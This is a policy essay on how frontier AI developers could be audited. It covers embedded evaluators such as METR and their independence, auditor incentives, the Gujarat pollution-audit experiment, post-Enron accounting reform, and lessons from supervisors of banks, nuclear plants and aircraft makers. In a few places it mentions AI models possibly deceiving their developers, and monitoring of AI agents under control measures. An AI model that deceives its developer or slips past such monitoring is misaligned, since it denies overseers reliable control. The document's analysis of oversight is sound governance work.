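One clear improvement in the newer agreements over the early pilot is that evaluators can tell readers more about what they were unable to see. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. METR can say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. These disclosures don't replace the missing evidence, but they help readers avoid mistaking a lack of access for a finding that there were no problems.

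All the arrangements are voluntary, and the developers could decline to renew them. Sending METR away would now embarrass Anthropic, since it announced the team's arrival and journalists would ask why the team had left. Anthropic could more easily reduce access by answering fewer questions or approving requests more slowly while the six evaluators stayed on site.

On the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2, because METR could check the company's claims against internal data and interviews. But AAL-2 calls for a broad assessment of the company's risks, while METR's November report dealt with one question and the OpenAI pilots are narrower still.

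### Is METR independent enough?

METR appears in most of these arrangements, so its independence matters a great deal. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat "No". The essay was a response to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and it appeared a month before the METR team's arrival was announced.

Gyges's most serious complaint is about METR's personal ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

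The second complaint is about METR's funding. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had received money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved. These connections show how closely linked the people and organisations are, but they are weak evidence that anyone influenced METR's conclusions.

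Axios reported similar concerns in Washington. Some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

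Friendship with Anthropic's staff might make METR too lenient, while a belief that AI could destroy humanity might make it too alarmist. These biases won't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator with both might exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still think too well of the company that seems to share its fears.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating models. METR's record is also some evidence of its independence, because it includes two findings that a captured evaluator would have had little reason to publish. In the spring, METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate, and in November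 it judged that the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic said they had not.

Still, neither finding required Anthropic to stop anything, and METR agreed with the company that the immediate risk was low. We don't yet know what would happen if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use. METR could publish that conclusion but has no authority to enforce it, which Gyges also objects to.

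In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Amodei made the comparison with a bank supervisor, and Gyges faults METR for not correcting it, but the disagreement is partly about what to call the work. METR can be a good investigator without being a regulator, as long as governments don't treat its presence as a reason not to have one.

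Daily contact with a company's staff may weaken an evaluator's independence, even if the evaluator starts with no ties to the company. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, have Friday drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators between companies might help, though each new team would need time to learn where to look.

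METR is also small. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Chiodo thinks an audit team should include an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. By this standard, six people are far too few to audit Anthropic. But two and a half people were enough to investigate one well-chosen question, and a parliamentary committee took notice of their answer. Small teams can do useful investigations, as long as nobody assumes they are also monitoring the rest of what a developer does.

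METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to hire. It may struggle to hire people without ties to the industry, because many of those who know how to train a frontier model learned by working for a developer.

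## Who should choose, pay and license the auditors?

METR refuses cash from the developers it studies, but a commercial audit firm depends on its clients' fees. The six companies that signed the White House accord will each choose, and presumably pay, their own auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, because it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

### When honesty pays

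Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault at a developer. If it reports the fault, it loses a client worth R in future profits. If it hides the fault, it keeps the client, but there is a chance q that somebody later exposes the false report. Exposure would cost the auditor L in fines, lawsuits and lost business. Honesty is the more profitable choice only if

qL > R

Suppose the client is worth $10 million to the auditor (R), exposure would cost the auditor $50 million (L), and the chance of exposure is 10 per cent (q). Hiding the fault then has an expected cost of $5 million, so the auditor gains by hiding it. Using random re-checks to raise q to 30 per cent, or raising L to $150 million, would increase that expected cost to $15 million and make honest reporting more profitable. If somebody other than the developer chose the auditor, an honest report would lose the auditor little or no business,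 so R would be close to zero.

Most auditors also want to do their job properly, which the formula ignores. But Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that people who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't judge that client impartially, even when they try.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different rules can make auditors more honest comes from a study of factories in Gujarat, India, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories in the state with a high potential for pollution have had to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

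The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the readings.

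For 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator put a random half of 473 factories under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

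Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for airborne particles. Independent re-checks found that only 41 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit, and the new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems during the same period and reported more pollution under the new one, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the whole effect.

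Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest factories put less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories. Honest reports would probably have made much less difference if nobody had acted on them.

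Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't measure what each one achieved. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if there were no re-checks.

An AI audit is harder to re-check than an audit of chimney emissions. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same instruments and compare the result with the legal limit. No law sets a number for adequate control of an AI agent, and two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about it. But a second auditor could more easily check some important facts about a developer, such as whether monitoring software ran on every internal test in June or whether staff answered each severe alert within 30 minutes.

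### US financial auditors after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen lost its business in 2002. The risk of losing the entire firm had not kept the auditors honest, perhaps because the people responsible thought exposure was unlikely, or because losing Enron would have hurt them more than it would have hurt their colleagues in other offices.

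Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act gave a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, the power to hire, pay and oversee a company's auditor. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects samples of their audits and can fine or ban them. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so a company can't punish the board by refusing to pay. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. The company still pays its own auditor, and Duflo and colleagues did not count any of this as a fundamental change in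 auditors' incentives.

Inspections seem to have improved audits anyway. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reforms, and that they tended to be the worse ones. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) makes a cleaner comparison, using auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Only some countries let American inspectors in, and the auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls.

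The overall effect of the act is less certain. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed the research in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) and concluded that financial reporting had apparently improved, but that the evidence for the act as the cause was weak. Audits also still have many faults. PCAOB staff reported that in 39 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. (Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.)

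Auditors can also try to cheat the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The information came from a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired and a current one who wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. Similar leaks could easily happen in AI safety, where people often move between evaluators and developers.

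### Five designs for AI

The designs that people have proposed for AI audits give these jobs to different parties:

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses | Who loses if the auditor misses a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-hired auditors | Developer | Developer | Often nobody | Mostly the victims; the auditor's reputation may suffer |
| Licensed verification organisations | Developer, from a list | Developer | Government | Mostly the victims; the verifier may lose its licence |
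| Standards board with inspected auditors | Developer's directors | Developer | Inspection board | Mostly the victims; the board can fine or ban the auditor |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer chooses an insurer | Developer, through premiums | Insurance regulators | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy |
| Assignment by a public body | Public body | Developers, through a common fund | Public body | Mostly the victims; the auditor may get no more work |

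### Auditors hired by the developer

Developers who hire their own auditors can start immediately, choose people who understand their systems, and control who sees their secrets. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, make the methods more independent and bring in extra expertise. But it recommends them only "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when to have one.

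The accord's promise to hire auditors has a similar gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the same firm to design its safety controls and then audit them. It could also agree to an audit too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers might still take a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

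Money is a particular problem for small evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many could easily come to depend on the companies they assess. Even an evaluator that takes no cash may need a developer's computing power. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied free to investigate the Hugging Face breach. METR also had to rely on a model from the same family as those that carried out the attack. METR has raised tens of millions of dollars and could probably have paid for the credits itself, but a smaller group might have had to drop the investigation.

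Defenders of company-hired auditors can reply that an audit firm depends on its reputation, so one dishonest report could hurt it far more than losing one client. This argument is stronger for a firm with hundreds of clients than for a specialist in frontier AI, which might have only five or six. Losing one would do the specialist serious harm, and the others might not mind if it were known to be lenient.

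### Licensed verification organisations

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the auditors be private regulators that are licensed by government and compete for customers. Developers would have to buy the services of one. Government would set the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. Each regulator would work out how to achieve that outcome, and could write its own rules, monitor companies and penalise violations. Government would audit the regulators.

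They want competing specialists to turn broad goals into technical rules, because officials find this hard to do for fast-changing systems. But they consider how much risk to accept for how much benefit a political choice, which they don't want to leave to industry. They also hope that competition will produce better inspection technology, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions.

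American legislators have taken up parts of the idea under the name "independent verification organisations":

- The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.
- Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.
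- California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, tells a state agency to set requirements for verifiers' expertise, methods and independence. A companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from audits that check compliance with state law from 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

California doesn't require developers to use a verifier. The software trade association BSA welcomed amendments in August that made this clear and removed a planned state commission on AI standards. It still opposed the bill, partly because national and international standards were unfinished and a separate Californian system could conflict with them. Governor Gavin Newsom may go further: on 18 November he announced next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

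When verifiers compete for business, developers may shop for the most lenient one. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, makes this its main criticism of the American proposals. Licensing auditors doesn't remove R from their calculation, because the developer can still take its business to another licensed firm.

Other licensed markets have had this problem. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests and found that private garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Credit rating agencies, usually paid by the companies they rate, behaved similarly. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, found that when the agency Fitch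 won business from its two larger rivals, the rivals' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting defaults.

A certificate that protects a developer in court could make the problem worse, because a lenient verifier's certificate would be worth even more. An earlier version of SB 813 offered such protection, but the final law created only a voluntary framework.

Hadfield and Clark propose that government measure the results and take away the licence of any verifier that fails. That should work for harms that happen often enough to measure, such as fraudulent payments or discrimination in hiring. It would work badly for an AI catastrophe, since a careless verifier and a careful one could both have a perfect record for ten years. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model won't suit every case. For rare disasters, government would have to re-check the verifiers' work instead of waiting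 for results, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It would then need public inspectors with some of the technical skill that the market was supposed to supply.

### A standards board and inspectors

Auditors also need a standard to check against. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work* (2026) that developers already have safety committees, frameworks and outside testers, but that no independent person checks whether they followed their own process. He thinks every frontier developer should have to meet a written standard, and that auditors should verify that it does.

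He takes his model from international accounting. The profession set up its own standards committee in 1973. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed, and in 2001 a new board, independent of the industry, replaced it. The board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and were paid by a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards.

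Gadinis prefers this to a federal AI agency because of the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He reads the decision to mean that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, so a president could dismiss an AI regulator who annoyed a company friendly with the administration.

But a standards board alone wouldn't reveal whether an auditor had done the work. American accounting relies on the PCAOB's inspectors for that, and the SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and can remove them. If the president controls the SEC, an AI inspection board built the same way would bring back the political influence that Gadinis wants to avoid. To prevent this, regulators from several countries could share control of the inspectors, as they already share the veto over appointments in international accounting. However, the United States might not let foreign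 officials oversee inspections of its most valuable companies.

Timing is another difficulty. Accountants had 28 years between the first committee and the independent board, and they were measuring things like debts and sales. Nobody yet knows how to write a reliable test for whether an advanced model will deceive its developer. A standards board could begin with procedures that auditors can already check, such as requiring developers to log every internal test and to keep product managers from deciding the pay of safety staff. The danger is that developers would treat compliance as proof that their models are safe.

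### Insurers who risk their own capital

In the other designs, an auditor that misses a danger loses reputation or its licence, or pays a fine, while others suffer most of the harm. AI Frontiers proposes changing this by requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would have to pay the claims, so it would have a financial reason to inspect carefully.

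The Institute for Law & AI explains in a blog post why insurers often act as private regulators. They can attract customers by making the insured activity safer, which lets them charge less. After selling a policy, they keep the savings from any accidents they prevent. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and use devices that record how people drive. An AI insurer might offer a lower premium to a developer that monitored all its internal tests, or refuse to cover one that didn't.

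Insurers currently know too little to do this well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly learned to price the risk without building the means to verify customers' security and make them reduce that risk.

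Catastrophes are even harder for insurers to handle. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and the law requires it to carry $1 billion of cover. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. The insurer would therefore spend at most $1 million a year on prevention, even though preventing the disaster would be worth $100 million a year. The premium is also mostly guesswork. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the fair premium is $10 million a year by the first estimate and $100,000 by the second.

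An insurer might also choose the low estimate to win the business. It could collect premiums for many years before a disaster showed that the estimate was too low, and by then the managers who sold the policy might have collected their bonuses and retired.

Supporters of insurance have suggested ways to raise more money to cover the largest losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their money if a defined disaster happened. Regulators could require developers to issue a minimum amount of these bonds as a condition of their licence. This would increase the capital at stake, but investors would still need somebody inside the company to tell them how large the risk was.

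Trout (2024) would have the government provide the insurance instead. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join and pay fees based on their risk, so careless developers would pay more. The government can pay for larger disasters than private insurers can, but Trout concedes that it couldn't pay for an existential one either. The government would also have to estimate the risk to set the fees, so it would still need good evaluators.

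Insurance seems most promising for accidents like the July breach, which cause substantial losses that an insurer can still afford to cover. It also depends on the law making developers liable. If victims can't win their cases, an insurer will have few claims to pay and little reason to inspect developers.

### Auditors assigned by a public body

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) offers the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to companies. An auditor could then write a harsh report about OpenAI without worrying about whether OpenAI would hire it again.

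But the fees would be optional for developers, which would partly restore the old conflict of interest. If auditors became too strict, developers could stop paying, and the whole pool would lose money. A compulsory fee, like the one that supports the PCAOB, would avoid this.

Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all measuring the same pollutants. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and their specialties differ. A clearinghouse that assigned a biological weapons assessment to cybersecurity experts would get an independent report of little value. It could instead draw at random from the two or three qualified groups in each subject, and steady funding might lead to more such groups.

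Developers may also distrust whoever makes the assignment. Anthropic might reasonably object if the government that designated it a supply-chain risk also chose its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and sees private auditors under public oversight partly as a response to this. A public lottery with fixed rules would leave officials less room for favouritism, although they would still decide who qualified to enter.

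In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar system, in which a board would assign credit rating agencies to certain financial products so that banks could no longer choose their own. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never introduced it. Honest audits may also cost more. In Gujarat the central fund paid nearly twice what factories had been paying, though much of the factories' money had gone to audits with missing measurements.

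### Harms that a narrow audit misses

An honest, well-paid auditor can still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited for bias.

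The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The audit compares results by race and sex but not by age or disability. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them.

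Frontier AI audits could have a similar blind spot. In a September paper, the center noted that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An auditor could confirm that a model won't help anyone build a weapon but not check whether it treats job applicants fairly or whether the police use it to follow protesters.

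There is a reasonable case for auditing catastrophic risks separately from harms such as discrimination. They require different experts and more secrecy, and an auditor who has to examine every risk may not examine any of them thoroughly. Discrimination also depends heavily on how an employer or a police force uses a model, which an auditor at the developer may never see. But an auditor who covers only catastrophic risks should state that limit prominently in the report. Otherwise, a government department might buy the model believing that the auditor had found it safe in general.

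Miranda Bogen, who runs the center's AI governance lab and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, also doubts that testing alone will accomplish much. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said in September. In Gujarat, the factories that cleaned up most were those with the most to fear from the regulator, which supports her view.

### Smaller developers and the business of auditing

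Audits cost small companies proportionally more. A $2 million audit would take 0.4 per cent of a developer's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million, but 20 per cent if it were $10 million. Coates and Srinivasan found that the direct costs of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also fell disproportionately on smaller companies. Congress later exempted the smallest companies from the Act's requirement that an auditor examine their financial controls.

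The Center for Democracy and Technology warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from competitors who can't afford to comply. OpenAI supported both of California's auditing laws and backs the FRONTIER Act. It may sincerely want better oversight, especially after July, but it can also afford an audit more easily than a new rival can. Illinois avoids most of this problem by applying its audit duty only to developers with revenue above $500 million. However, a revenue threshold misses a small company with a very capable model. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that company, and public money could help it pay for the audit.

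Prospective auditors have interests of their own. Desai's firm, Schellman, provides accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses, and would probably gain if the White House accord required accredited auditors. Her criticism of the accord is still correct, but the details of such a requirement could decide who gets the work. Requiring the credentials that accounting and cybersecurity firms already hold might exclude METR or Apollo Research, which know much more about how frontier models misbehave. A requirement based only on technical skill might admit researchers who have never tested whether a company's managers follow their own rules. Desai thinks audits need both kinds of expertise, so a licensing body could approve teams that combine them instead of requiring every firm to have both.

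## What does experience with bank, nuclear and aviation supervisors show?

Some public supervisors stay at the companies they oversee, whereas auditors usually examine a company for a few weeks or months and then leave. US bank regulators keep examiners at the largest banks all year, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has inspectors with their own offices at nuclear plants. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

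### How the three systems work

Several agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks such as Wells Fargo, and the Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes how supervision has changed. Examiners used to come about once a year and judge the quality of a bank's loans on that date. In the 1990s they began to look more at how banks manage risk, because new financial products were changing the business too fast for yearly examinations to keep up. They now meet managers often, read internal reports and compare each bank with its peers.

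An examiner who finds a weakness usually sends the bank a confidential notice called a "matter requiring attention". The bank proposes a plan with deadlines, and the examiners track its progress. If the bank does too little, the regulator can move on to public orders and penalties.

The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident the following year. Most sites have at least two inspectors, who walk around the plant, watch tests, attend meetings and read the records of problems that staff have reported. The company must give them free office space, and its employees may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. The NRC can act on how people behave as well as on faulty equipment. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been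 sleeping on duty.

In aviation, the FAA must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Federal law lets the agency delegate much of this work. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees have done this work for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA office that oversaw them had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. Delegation saves public money and uses the engineers who know the aircraft best. The main argument for letting AI developers police themselves is the same.

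| | Large banks | Nuclear plants | Aircraft manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Federal law lets examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and question staff under oath | NRC rules give resident inspectors the same access as plant employees | FAA staff can inspect factories, records and tests |
| What supervisors examine beyond the product | Risk management, pay, complaints, the board | Staffing, how managers handle reported problems, whether staff feel free to speak up; rarely pay | Quality systems and pressure on the employees who act for the FAA; rarely pay |
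| Who pays | Banks, through fees | Mostly plant owners, through fees | The manufacturer pays its own employees; taxes fund most of the FAA |
| How long an inspector stays | Usually five years for the lead examiner | Up to seven years | No standard rotation for the manufacturer's employees |
| What the supervisor can order | Corrections, fines, limits on growth, dividends and mergers | Corrections, fines, a shutdown, loss of the licence | Design changes, fines, limits on production, grounding of aircraft |

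Some of the nuclear details may change, because President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to rewrite its rules.

### Banks that receive more attention

Whether supervision works is hard to measure because supervisors spend most of their time on banks that are large or in trouble. Simply comparing closely supervised banks with other banks could therefore make supervision look harmful. Hirtle and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve System's 12 districts, whose borders were drawn about a century ago. Each district's supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in their own area. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion of assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A bank with $26 billion would therefore be a priority in St Louis but not in New York.

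Examiners' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that the top five or so banks in a district received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The closely supervised banks had 15 to 25 per cent lower rates of non-performing loans, which borrowers have largely stopped repaying. Their earnings also varied less, and the difference in risk was greatest during downturns. Yet they were about as profitable as the others and did not grow significantly more slowly.

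The researchers could not tell which of the supervisors' actions helped. They suggest that a supervisor's interest may help a bank's risk managers in arguments with colleagues who want quick profits. This could matter at an AI developer, where a safety team may already know about a problem but lack the influence to stop a test. However, the study excludes the largest banks, because no similar bank elsewhere receives less supervisory attention and could serve as a comparison. Those banks are probably the most like frontier developers, since both are powerful and hard to replace.

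### Savings institutions that lost their supervisors

In 1983 an office move accidentally weakened federal supervision of savings institutions in five southern states. The federal body that supervised them moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned, many of them unwilling to move on the terms offered. Only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles. Supervision stayed weak for about two years, while the written rules were the same as for federally chartered savings institutions elsewhere.

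The institutions responded by taking more risk. By the end of 1985 they had raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points more than similar institutions in other districts. They also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster and used accounting tricks to look better funded than they were. The extra risk-taking stopped in early 1986, when other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations.

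The region's oil boom and bust in the same period could have produced a similar pattern, but the result held when Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, since oil mattered little in both states. Commercial banks in the affected region had a different supervisor, and they did not take extra risks. The researchers roughly estimate that the loss of supervision caused 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

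The experience of savings institutions is unusually good evidence that rules need people to enforce them. These institutions had fewer supervisors at a time when they also had new temptations, because Congress had recently allowed them to make riskier investments. AI developers also face new temptations, because their models keep making new activities possible.

### Two examiners, one bank

Supervisors also differ in how strict they are. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that does not depend on the bank's health. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings each gave to the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades.

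The gap was widest for the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. In states with more lenient examiners, more banks failed and the failures cost more. This makes it less likely that the federal examiners were simply too harsh, though it does not prove that leniency caused the failures.

All three studies had at least one author at the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in finding that supervision works and that its own examiners do it well. State regulators complained about this in response to the rotation study. The results are still fairly convincing because of the research designs, especially the check against commercial banks.

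Oversight can also be expensive. *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, by Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, studied 91 banking groups before and after Congress relaxed some rules in 2018. The large banks that benefited took more risk, but they also earned more and spent less on compliance. This doesn't contradict the finding that closer attention from supervisors left profits about the same, because Congress changed written rules. It suggests that an AI supervisor should try checking whether developers follow a few important rules before adding many new ones.

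The evidence on nuclear inspectors is more limited. Jonathan Feinstein's *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) found that inspectors differed considerably in how well they detected violations, so a plant's record depended partly on who inspected it.

### The New York Fed before the financial crisis

Supervision that helps on average can still fail badly. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners at some of the largest US banks while those banks built up the risks behind the 2008 crisis. Beim (2014) told a Senate hearing that in late spring 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, had asked for a study of what had gone wrong.

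David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed staff and wrote a confidential report. It described examiners who deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their superiors, and softened their findings until everyone could agree. One employee recalled seeing signs of capture within three weeks of starting. The examiners had access to the banks but often lacked the confidence or support to challenge what the banks told them. Beim recommended hiring independent-minded experts and encouraging them to disagree.

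In 2011, the New York Fed assigned Carmen Segarra, one of the new specialists it had hired, to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded meetings, and extracts became public in 2014. In some extracts, colleagues who had doubts about one of Goldman's deals raised those doubts with the bank only gently.

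The New York Fed denied that it had fired Segarra for her findings, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. Hockett (2014), a law professor who had recently worked with the New York Fed's legal department, told the Senate that the press reports pointed to possible shortcomings in how the New York Fed had carried out experts' recommendations. So a supervisor may struggle to correct its deference to the firms it oversees even after recognizing the problem.

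### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo wanted each household to buy eight of its products, a target called "Going for Gr-Eight". Employees under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without customers' permission and sometimes forged their signatures. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million over as many as 2 million fake accounts, according to Fox Business's *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices*.

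The OCC's examiners had seen signs of the problem more than six years earlier. In January 2010 they asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the bank's branches, about 700 internal complaints that employees were cheating to earn sales bonuses. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged people to complain. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that the examiners investigated further or asked the bank for an analysis of the risk.

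They had several other chances:

- In 2010 they noted that they knew of no assessment of the risks of the eight-product target, but took no appropriate action.
- In 2011 they planned a 66-day review of pay below executive level. Managers at the OCC cut it to a 20-day look at the bank's own auditing, which reached no conclusions on pay.
- In 2013 they reviewed the sales bonuses only at a "high level" and found nothing that would encourage aggressive selling. They tested none of the employees' allegations, and cited limited staff.

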